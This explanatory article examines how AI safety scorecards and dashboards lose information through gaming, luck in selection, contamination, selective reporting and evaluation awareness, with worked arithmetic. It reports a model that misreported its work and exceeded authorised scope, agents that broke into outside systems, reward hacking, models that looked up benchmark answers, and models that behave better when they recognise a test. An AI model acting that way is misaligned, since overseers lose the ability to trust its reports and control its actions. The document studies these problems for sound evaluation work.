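# Metric gaming and proxy corruption in AI safety scorecards and dashboards

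## Safety scorecards, proxies and the information a score carries

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of safety indicators for AI models or the companies that develop them, usually with grades or a ranking. An indicator is one measured item, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. A dashboard is a regularly updated display of such indicators, which may be internal or public. Publishers often combine several indicators into one number or grade, called a composite score, which is usually what appears in headlines.

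Most readers of a scorecard want to know about a target property that nobody can measure directly. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, wants a low risk of serious harm to its patients over years of use. The hospital can look up a proxy, an indicator that stands in for the target property, such as the refusal rate on a few hundred test prompts. Some publishers openly acknowledge the gap between the two. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which describes an industry consortium's safety grades for chatbots, notes that the test covers only the hazards in its own standard, that it uses artificial single prompts instead of sustained conversations, and that errors by the model that judges the replies add substantial uncertainty. A good grade means low risk, or lower risk than a reference group of available models, but not the absence of risk.

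Problems start when people act on the proxy. If a grade wins customers, developers have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way to do so may leave the target property unchanged. Metric gaming is deliberate action that raises a score without a matching gain in the target property. Proxy corruption is broader and includes any weakening of the link between proxy and target property that comes from using the proxy in decisions, whether or not anyone intended it.

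### Who rates whom, and who acts on the result

As late as 2024, AI developers had many safety tests to choose from, but few were in common use. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers reported results on narrow and idiosyncratic selections of benchmarks, so readers could rarely compare two models on the same test. The group, at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), responded by running five benchmarks on 24 models. Other organisations have since built scorecards, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judges that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing more slowly than deployment.

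Some scorecards rate companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine developers using public documents and a company survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on what they disclose, which is narrower than how safely they behave. Other scorecards rate models based on tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, is a public dashboard. Staff add each new model as they test it and keep a log of changes.

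| Scorecard | What it rates | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices of 9 companies, on 37 indicators | Public documents, benchmark results and a survey; experts grade |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford CRFM) | Disclosure by 13 companies, on 100 indicators | Company disclosures; researchers score |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Refusal behaviour of models | Four public evaluations and one of the firm's own |
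| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Hazardous capabilities, safeguards and agent behaviour of models, on 17 benchmarks | The firm's own tests, with private test items |

A company's grade and a model's score measure different things, and buyers easily confuse them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the Future of Life Institute's grades as a benchmark of vendor governance. The grades do not certify how any one model performs in production. A firm with excellent disclosure can release a model that is vulnerable to a simple attack, so the article advises procurement teams to request current evaluation results, independent tests and incident-response procedures separately.

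It also matters who supplies the evidence. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and a developer that picks the tests, runs them and writes up the results can easily make its models look safer than they are. Outside raters reduce that problem but do not remove it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One of NVIDIA's open models still came out as the most vulnerable on the tracker's test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions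 in material the model reads.

The publishers want people to act on these numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that reputational pressure pushes companies towards higher standards. Artificial Analysis wants to help users and decision-makers choose a model. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes for a "race to the top". These aims are reasonable, because a scorecard improves nothing unless people act on it. But the same pressure that is supposed to make companies safer also gives them a reason to game the scores.

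### A release that failed its safety tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reports its work.

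OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and news of the cancellation came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain's remark that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI thus faced a trade-off between persistence, which users want, and restraint, and it held the model back because of poor results on restraint.

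It is unclear how much the scores themselves influenced OpenAI's decision to stop a flagship launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* mentions two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than the previous version, but the original report in the *Wall Street Journal* did not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had set the passing threshold in advance. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer in which its agents had broken into outside systems, and the same scores might have led to a different decision at a calmer time. Still, OpenAI gave the test results as its reason, so anyone who would have profited from the launch had a motive to want better scores.

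### Goodhart, Campbell and four kinds of failure

Worries about using statistics this way long predate AI safety. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His point was that even if two quantities have moved together for years, that history is a poor basis for predicting what will happen once a government starts using one of them to guide policy.

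The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes further than Goodhart's law. A benchmark that developers chase may become uninformative, and it may also make their models worse by drawing safety staff away from hazards that no benchmark covers.

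Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, who quote both statements, separate four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors of measurement, so the winners are on average less good than they look.
- Extremal: pushing a score to an extreme takes systems into conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
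- Causal: the person relying on the proxy intervenes in the system and, by doing so, changes how the proxy relates to the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, exploits the fact that decisions depend on the proxy.

Metric gaming by a developer belongs to the adversarial kind. The other three kinds can occur even when everyone is honest. In a causal failure, for example, a safety team might notice that its safer models refuse more often, and so train the next model to refuse more often. If good judgement about risk caused the earlier refusals, the new model may learn to refuse without acquiring that judgement. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the kinds also mix in practice, and they hold that any inexact metric is subject to the regressional kind.

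### What a pass is worth

A proxy has become corrupt when people should learn less from it than before. The informational value of a score is how much seeing it should change a well-informed reader's belief, or decision, about the target property.

Suppose 100 of 200 models meet a safety standard. A test passes 90 of those 100 and, by mistake, 20 of the others. Of the 110 models that pass, 90 meet the standard, so a reader who knows only that a model passed should put the chance that it meets the standard at 90/110, or about 82%, up from 50% before seeing the result.

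Now let developers tune their models to the test. The models that meet the standard pass as often as before, but 70 of the 100 others now pass as well. There are 160 passes, still with 90 deserved, and the chance falls to 90/160, or 56%. In general, with *p* for the share of models that meet the standard, *a* for the pass rate among them and *b* for the pass rate among the rest:

chance that a passing model meets the standard = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

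For a given *p*, the information a pass carries depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which fell from 4.5 before the tuning to about 1.3 after it. When the two rates are equal, a pass carries no information.

The loss may be larger for decisions than for beliefs. Suppose a buyer will deploy a model only if it has at least a 75% chance of meeting the standard. Before the tuning, a pass changed the buyer's decision from "no" to "yes". Afterwards, a pass still raises the buyer's estimate from 50% to 56%, but the decision is "no" either way, so the result no longer helps this buyer decide.

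The tuning weakens a failing result less than a passing one as evidence. Before the tuning, 90 models failed and 10 of them met the standard, so a failing model had an 11% chance of meeting it. After the tuning, 40 fail, including 10 that meet the standard, so the chance rises to 25%, which is still well below 50%. Bad results deserve more attention than good ones when developers have been working to produce good ones. This is a reason to take the GPT-6.1 Astra result seriously even though OpenAI published little about it, because the company ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in a pass.

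### Four explanations of a rising score

In the example of the 200 models, tuning raised the overall pass rate from 55% to 80%. A journalist who saw only that figure might well report a great advance in safety. The same rise could also have occurred because the models really improved or because the publisher made the test easier. Another possibility is saturation, in which nearly all rated systems score close to the maximum, so the score no longer separates them. The numbers below are again invented.

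| What happened | Models that meet the standard | Pass rate among them | Pass rate among the rest | Overall pass rate | Chance that a passing model meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% | 82% |
| Real improvement | 86% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 96% |
| Easier test | 50% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Gaming | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Saturation | 50% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 51% |

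Three of the rows have the same overall pass rate, but the reliability of a pass ranges from 56% to 96% among them. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the overall pass rate, some of which is easy to gather.

A change in the test is the easiest to detect, because evaluators can run an old, unaltered model on both versions and see whether its score changes. The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points, to 41, in the 2025 edition, but Stanford CRFM explains that this edition added indicators, made several others stricter and included some companies for the first time. The fall alone is therefore poor evidence that any given company had become more secretive. A test can also differ between versions that share a name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes results from HELM Safety's version of a well-known test of whether models refuse harmful requests.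 That version gives each request to the model directly, whereas the original wraps requests in 16 methods of attack, so a high score on HELM Safety's version is weak evidence of how a model would do on the original.

The spread of scores across all rated systems shows whether a benchmark is saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench as saturated on data from 81 models, and it also marks SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest as saturated. All three are among the five benchmarks with which HELM Safety began. The yes-or-no label does not show how tightly the 81 scores cluster, and saturation does not prove gaming, since models may have genuinely learned to refuse blunt requests. But a buyer learns little from another point gained near the ceiling. Saturation also affects the Future of Life Institute's company grades, which use HELM Safety as one indicator.

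Real improvement and gaming are hard to tell apart because both raise the score while the test stays the same. A model that has become safer should also do better on new test items of the same kind that its developer has never seen, on other tests of the same property, and eventually in records of harm from actual use. A gain from gaming should shrink or vanish on unfamiliar items. Neither sign is conclusive. New items may happen to be harder, which would make a real gain look like gaming. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a capacity known as evaluation awareness, and behave well on familiar and unfamiliar items alike but worse in actual use. Scores can at most raise the suspicion of gaming, because gaming is deliberate by definition. Establishing it takes evidence of what the developer did, such as training data that contain the test items.

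OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan lists with the date 17 November 2026, cheated in only 0.8% of runs on the tracker's test of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task to get credit without doing the work. This result is encouraging, and it comes from an outside test with private items. But cheating on a task is a different problem from exceeding one's authority or misreporting one's actions, which are the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. To find out whether OpenAI fixed those problems or only trained the new model to pass, an outsider would need its results on the two unnamed evaluations and on fresh tasks of the same kind.

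## How picking the highest score misleads when nobody cheats

When a hospital buys the chatbot with the best safety score, or a developer releases the best-scoring of several trained versions, the winner owes part of its lead to luck. This is the regressional failure, and a short calculation shows how much of the lead is luck when every developer is honest and the test is right on average.

### Half of the winner's lead

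Let *G* be the target property, here a model's true safety, and let *X* be the test's error. The score is *M* = *G* + *X*. Assume that *G* and *X* are independent, that both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), and that zero stands for the average of each. For normal variables, the best estimate of *G* from *M* is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Since the error is independent of true safety, that covariance is simply var(*G*), and the variance of *M* is var(*G*) + var(*X*). So:

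expected *G*, given *M* = *M* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*X*))

The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between models. It equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 if all the models are equally safe, in which case the ranking is pure luck.

With 20 candidate models, and a variance of 1 for both true safety and error, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the average top score is 2.64. True safety accounts for half the variance in scores, so the winner's expected true safety is 1.32, and the other half of its lead over the mean is error.

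| Candidates | Average top score | Expected true safety of the top scorer | Expected true safety of the safest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an expected safety of zero. But the more candidates there are, the more the winner's score overstates its safety. A small lead is also weak evidence that the winner is safer. With 20 candidates, the winner outscores the runner-up by 0.65 on average, and a lead of that size gives only about a 63% chance that the winner is the safer of the two.

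If evaluators test the winner again and none of the error carries over from the first test, its second score will average 1.32. A dashboard would then show a steep fall even though nobody had changed the model.

In practice, only part of the error in a score changes from one run to the next. That part comes from luck in the choice of prompts and in the model's replies, and a longer test shrinks it. The rest comes from a lasting mismatch between the test and the target property. A model that handles single artificial prompts well but long conversations badly will keep beating its rivals on a single-prompt test, however many prompts the evaluators add.

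### When the relation fails at the top

The formula assumes score and safety have the same relationship at every level, which isn't true in the extremal case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. Sometimes people fit a simple rule to ordinary cases, and the rule was never accurate far outside them. In other cases, the process itself changes at some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle, so readings near its limit are associated with more damage than the usual relationship would suggest.

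Something similar could easily happen with a refusal test. Among models that refuse between 50% and 90% of dangerous requests, a higher rate may well reflect better judgement. A model that refuses 99.9% may have reached that rate by rejecting any request that contains the word "poison". A reader who knows the variances can correct for ordinary luck by shrinking the top score, but correcting for this problem requires data from models that score that high, and a new scorecard has few of them.

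### Whether stricter selection helps, does nothing or does harm

How much picking the highest score misleads depends largely on how often the test makes very large errors. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. Huge values almost never occur in a normal distribution, which has a light tail. They are also rare in a power law, but its heavy tail makes them frequent enough to matter.

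*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model of a score as goal plus error. It works out what happens to the goal among the highest-scoring candidates as that group shrinks.

| True quality | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential (moderate tail) | Rises, then stays flat |
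| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law, heavier tail than the error | Power law | Keeps rising; the score becomes an excellent guide |
| No upper tail, unlimited downside | Heaviest tail for the worst candidates | Can fall without limit |

A hypothetical example shows why heavy tails are so harmful. Suppose a fault in the software that grades a safety test adds 10 points to the score of one of the 20 models above, chosen at random. That model will almost always come first, because the best of the others averages only about 2.6. Its expected true safety is zero, so picking the winner is no better than picking at random. If the fault mostly affects bad models, for example because the software counts garbled replies as refusals, picking the winner is worse than picking at random. The last row of the table shows an extreme version of this,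 which El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove can occur even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true quality.

They also offer a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If *ρ* is the correlation between score and goal across all candidates, the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is only a rule of thumb. In one of their own power-law examples, it was about the top 1 in 256, but the harm set in only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

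These results mostly assume that error is independent of true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In what the paper calls the benign case, both quantities are normal and true quality varies more than the error. Stricter selection then still raises true quality without limit, but the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches zero. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which stricter selection drives true quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A lighter tail therefore doesn't always mean less danger.

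In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) restate these results as three regimes: benign, weak (further optimisation is useless) and strong (further optimisation does harm). They argue that developers cannot know in advance which regime they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can measure the error's tail. That seems right. They also call the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since a model can go wrong in many ways that the proxy does not cover. This claim is less secure, because the theorems describe the limit of extreme selection, and a buyer choosing among 20 models is far from that limit. For scorecards, the more practical lesson is that a score far above all the others is the most likely to contain a huge error, so publishers should check it by hand before they print it.

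### Reward models, where the fall was measured

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from chatbot training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this can go before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

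They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best. Either way, the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n* selection the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started. *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the gains wear off. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline.

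The regression formula cannot explain the fall, because luck alone would make the gold score lag behind the proxy score but never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal effects. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. They did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because the models of the time were too weak for it.

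Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

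Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, after repeating the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. They liken reward optimisation to picking the best of many normal draws using noisy feedback, which is the 20-model example on a larger scale. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Both studies used a model in place of people, and neither shows where the peak would lie for real human preferences.

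A scorecard reader who picks the highest scorer from 20 finished models applies little optimization pressure. A developer who trains a model against the scorecard's automated judge applies much more, and could train past the point where the model's actual quality peaks without noticing, because the judge's score would still be rising.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The most thoroughly documented dispute about picking winners on a public ranking is over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models on capability, not safety. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Some of its authors disclose that they had submitted their own models to the site.

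"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The paper objects that, as in the 20-model example, the best of many noisy ratings is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

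It is harder to say how much picking the highest score inflates the result. The paper gives two figures for its own simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In a small real test, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059.

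In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. They said the ratings of the identical copies differed by no more than statistical noise, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. They also promised to mark a rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

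The operators are right about the simulation and about the identical copies. But the argument holds as long as the ratings are noisy. The copies' ratings had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high. That is well below the simulated gains but about twice the error implied by the operators' figure.

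LMArena's operators had stressed in an earlier reply that they publish a rating only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the point, because a company can use the private ratings to decide which model to release. Fresh votes eventually correct for luck, but until then the rating stays inflated. Under the old rules, LMArena could announce a new model after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, just when press attention was greatest. The new label helps, but it doesn't apply to a company that tests exactly 10 variants, and picking the best of 10 identical copies already produces about three-quarters as much bias as picking the best of 27.

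The same arithmetic applies to safety scores, but the study's point values do not, and the study is no evidence that any developer has picked safety results this way. If 20 versions of a model would each refuse 90% of dangerous requests in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best result on a 400-prompt test will average nearly 93%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real gap between the best result and 90% would probably be smaller.

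Inflated safety scores can be harder to correct than inflated Arena scores. The Arena's operators know how many variants a company has entered, and new votes keep arriving. A developer that runs a fixed safety test internally can try as many versions as it likes, and if it reports only the best result, no later data will correct the score.

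## Raising a model's test scores without making it safer

A score can overstate safety through luck. It can also do so when developers change a model, or choose which results to publish, in ways that raise the score but leave the model's behaviour in use much the same. Some of these changes are deliberate gaming and others are accidents.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the public web.

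Safety tests are more exposed to contamination than tests of knowledge in one respect. A model needs the answers as well as the questions to do well on a leaked maths test. But the right response to almost every item on a refusal test is to refuse, so a developer can train on the leaked questions alone.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of the dangerous requests it has never seen, and half of a test's items have leaked into its training data. If the model has learned to refuse all the leaked items, it will score 85%. With *c* for the share of items that leaked and *r* for the refusal rate on unfamiliar requests:

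score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*

The score has gone up by 15 points, but the model still answers 30% of new dangerous requests. An evaluator who knew which test items had leaked into the training data could recover *r*, the model's refusal rate on such requests, by scoring only the other items. Outsiders usually can't do this because developers keep their training data secret.

The clearest evidence comes from tests of capability, and some of it shows that models can raise their scores by looking up answers during a test, even if the test items weren't in their training data. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Blocking the site may also have removed legitimate help, so the 15% is only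 a rough measure of how much the copied answers contributed. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, found agents searching the project's history for information about later versions of the code.

The public evidence is much thinner for safety tests. Failure First's *annual report 2026*, a self-published source, claims that published safety benchmarks are contaminated. Its evidence is one small open model, Qwen3-8b, which refused 84.7% of the prompts in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, but complied with 98.3% of attacks from families that appear in no public dataset. The gap is large, but it does not establish contamination, because the new attacks differ in kind from AdvBench's plain requests. A model that had never seen AdvBench might also refuse plain requests and comply with elaborate ones. A fairer test would compare AdvBench's prompts with newly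 written plain requests on the same subjects.

### Training refusals on familiar wording

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still tune a model to the test. Many public safety prompts share a style: they are short, blunt and full of alarming words. If a safety team trains its model on thousands of similar requests, the model may learn to refuse requests because of their style. Its score then rises on both the original items and new ones in the same style, so removing leaked items from the test would not expose the problem. The model may still be just as willing to help when someone asks for the same thing in slang, inside a story or over several messages. This kind of training is also one cause of over-refusal, because the model may start to refuse harmless requests that contain the same words.

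The Qwen3-8b result fits this explanation at least as well as it fits contamination. The same is true of the finding from Gray Swan's tests of newer models, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Neither result shows what any developer intended, because a team that trains on blunt requests may just be using the examples it has.

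Most safety benchmarks test a narrow set of examples. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and sorted each by whether people are aware of the risk it tests and whether they understand it. They found that 170 (81%) test only known risks, with predetermined triggers such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers have anticipated, and just two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A developer who wants to tune a model to the typical safety benchmark therefore has a fixed and familiar target.

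Yu and colleagues also looked at how the benchmarks score behaviour. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A developer can therefore improve a model's score by fixing only its mildest failures. If a model fails 10 items out of 100 and the developer fixes the five mildest failures, the failure rate halves, although most of the potential harm remains. Only 72 of the benchmarks specify which risks they don't cover, so readers often get no warning of what a score leaves out.

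As a partial correction, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below is recalculated from their inputs.

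| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper reports about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, the values you get by swapping the two categories' shares of queries. Its main point holds despite this error, because the refusal rates look similar while the implied exposure differs by a factor of hundreds.

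The table also shows where a developer could raise its score with little effect on how many harmful requests get answered. Raising the refusal rate on self-harm by 2.2 points, to 100%, would prevent about one unrefused request per 100,000 queries. The same increase on sexual content would prevent about 130. If a scorecard averages the four refusal rates, both changes raise the score equally. Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, though, and one detailed answer about self-harm may do more damage than many answers about sex. The formula also assumes that real users phrase their requests roughly as the test does, which is doubtful if the model has been tuned to familiar wording.

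### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can raise its published scores without changing the model. Suppose a model averages 80% over ten safety benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 8 points between them. If the developer publishes only the best three, the average it reports will typically be about 88.5%. This resembles picking the best of many model variants, but the high scores need not come from luck. The model may really be better at those three tests than at the rest, and every published figure can be accurate.

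Developers can do this without breaking any rule, because they mostly decide for themselves what to report. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, while their reporting on safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks is patchy. A missing safety score is only weak evidence of a bad one, because most of these scores are missing and developers also skip tests for being expensive or out of date.

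The settings of a test leave as much room for choice as the tests themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, proposes recording every attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the success rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the risk from a determined attacker. On Gray Swan's test of chemical misuse, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 attempts would break the first model 51% of the time and the second 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much easier to get through than others and attackers learn from failure.

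Developers also choose which version of a model to test. They may run the tests with extra filters that some customers will not have, or test an early version and release a later one. In both cases, the tested system differs from the one that some or all customers use.

OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a public dashboard launched in May 2025, shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of self-reporting. It initially covered harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy (whether a model prioritizes the developer's instructions over a user's). Most models scored close to the maximum on the standard refusal test and far below it on factual accuracy. A dashboard that compares several generations of models on the same tests is better than a one-time figure in a launch announcement, and OpenAI deserves credit for including measures on which its models did poorly.

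OpenAI also said that the hub showed only part of its safety work and that it would update its tests as they became saturated. Replacing saturated tests is sensible because they are no longer informative. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated. Newer tests were not much better off, with 42.9% of those less than two years old highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. But a company that can replace saturated tests can also drop a test because its results have become embarrassing. Readers could more easily tell which reason applied if the company kept publishing results from the old test alongside the new one for a while.

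### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can inflate even a complete set of results on fresh items. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *A* its score in those runs and *U* its score in the others:

score = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*U*

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its behaviour there is close to *U*, so the score overstates safety by about *q*(*A* − *U*). If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the overstatement is zero, however often the model recognises one.

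Researchers have roughly measured *q*, the share of tests that a model recognises as tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If we invent scores of 99% for when the model recognises a test (*A*) and 90% for when it doesn't (*U*), that rise alone would lift the overall score from 90.2% to 91.9%, and the model would behave no better in use. The researchers detected awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any awareness the model did not write down.

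The same study also provides evidence that *A* and *U* differ. It mainly found that special training cut covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that covert actions became less likely when the model was aware of being tested and more likely when it was not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the fall is very large and most runs in the experiment described above contained no sign of awareness. The true improvement is probably smaller than 13% to 0.4% suggests, but nobody has established by how much.

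Anthropic tried a more direct check for the system card, or safety report, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in September 2025. Its researchers suppressed internal activity that they associated with the model recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Such results give something like a separate estimate of *U*, though an imperfect one, because suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways too.

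A model may learn to recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it has become better at reading context in general or because its training included many artificial tasks. Either can happen without gaming by the developer, but it would be gaming if the developer noticed the effect and kept it because it helped the scores.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also raise its score by cheating on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives examples of models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they did not cheat because they had misunderstood what users want. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that such examples come from particular tasks and do not show how common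 cheating is in general.

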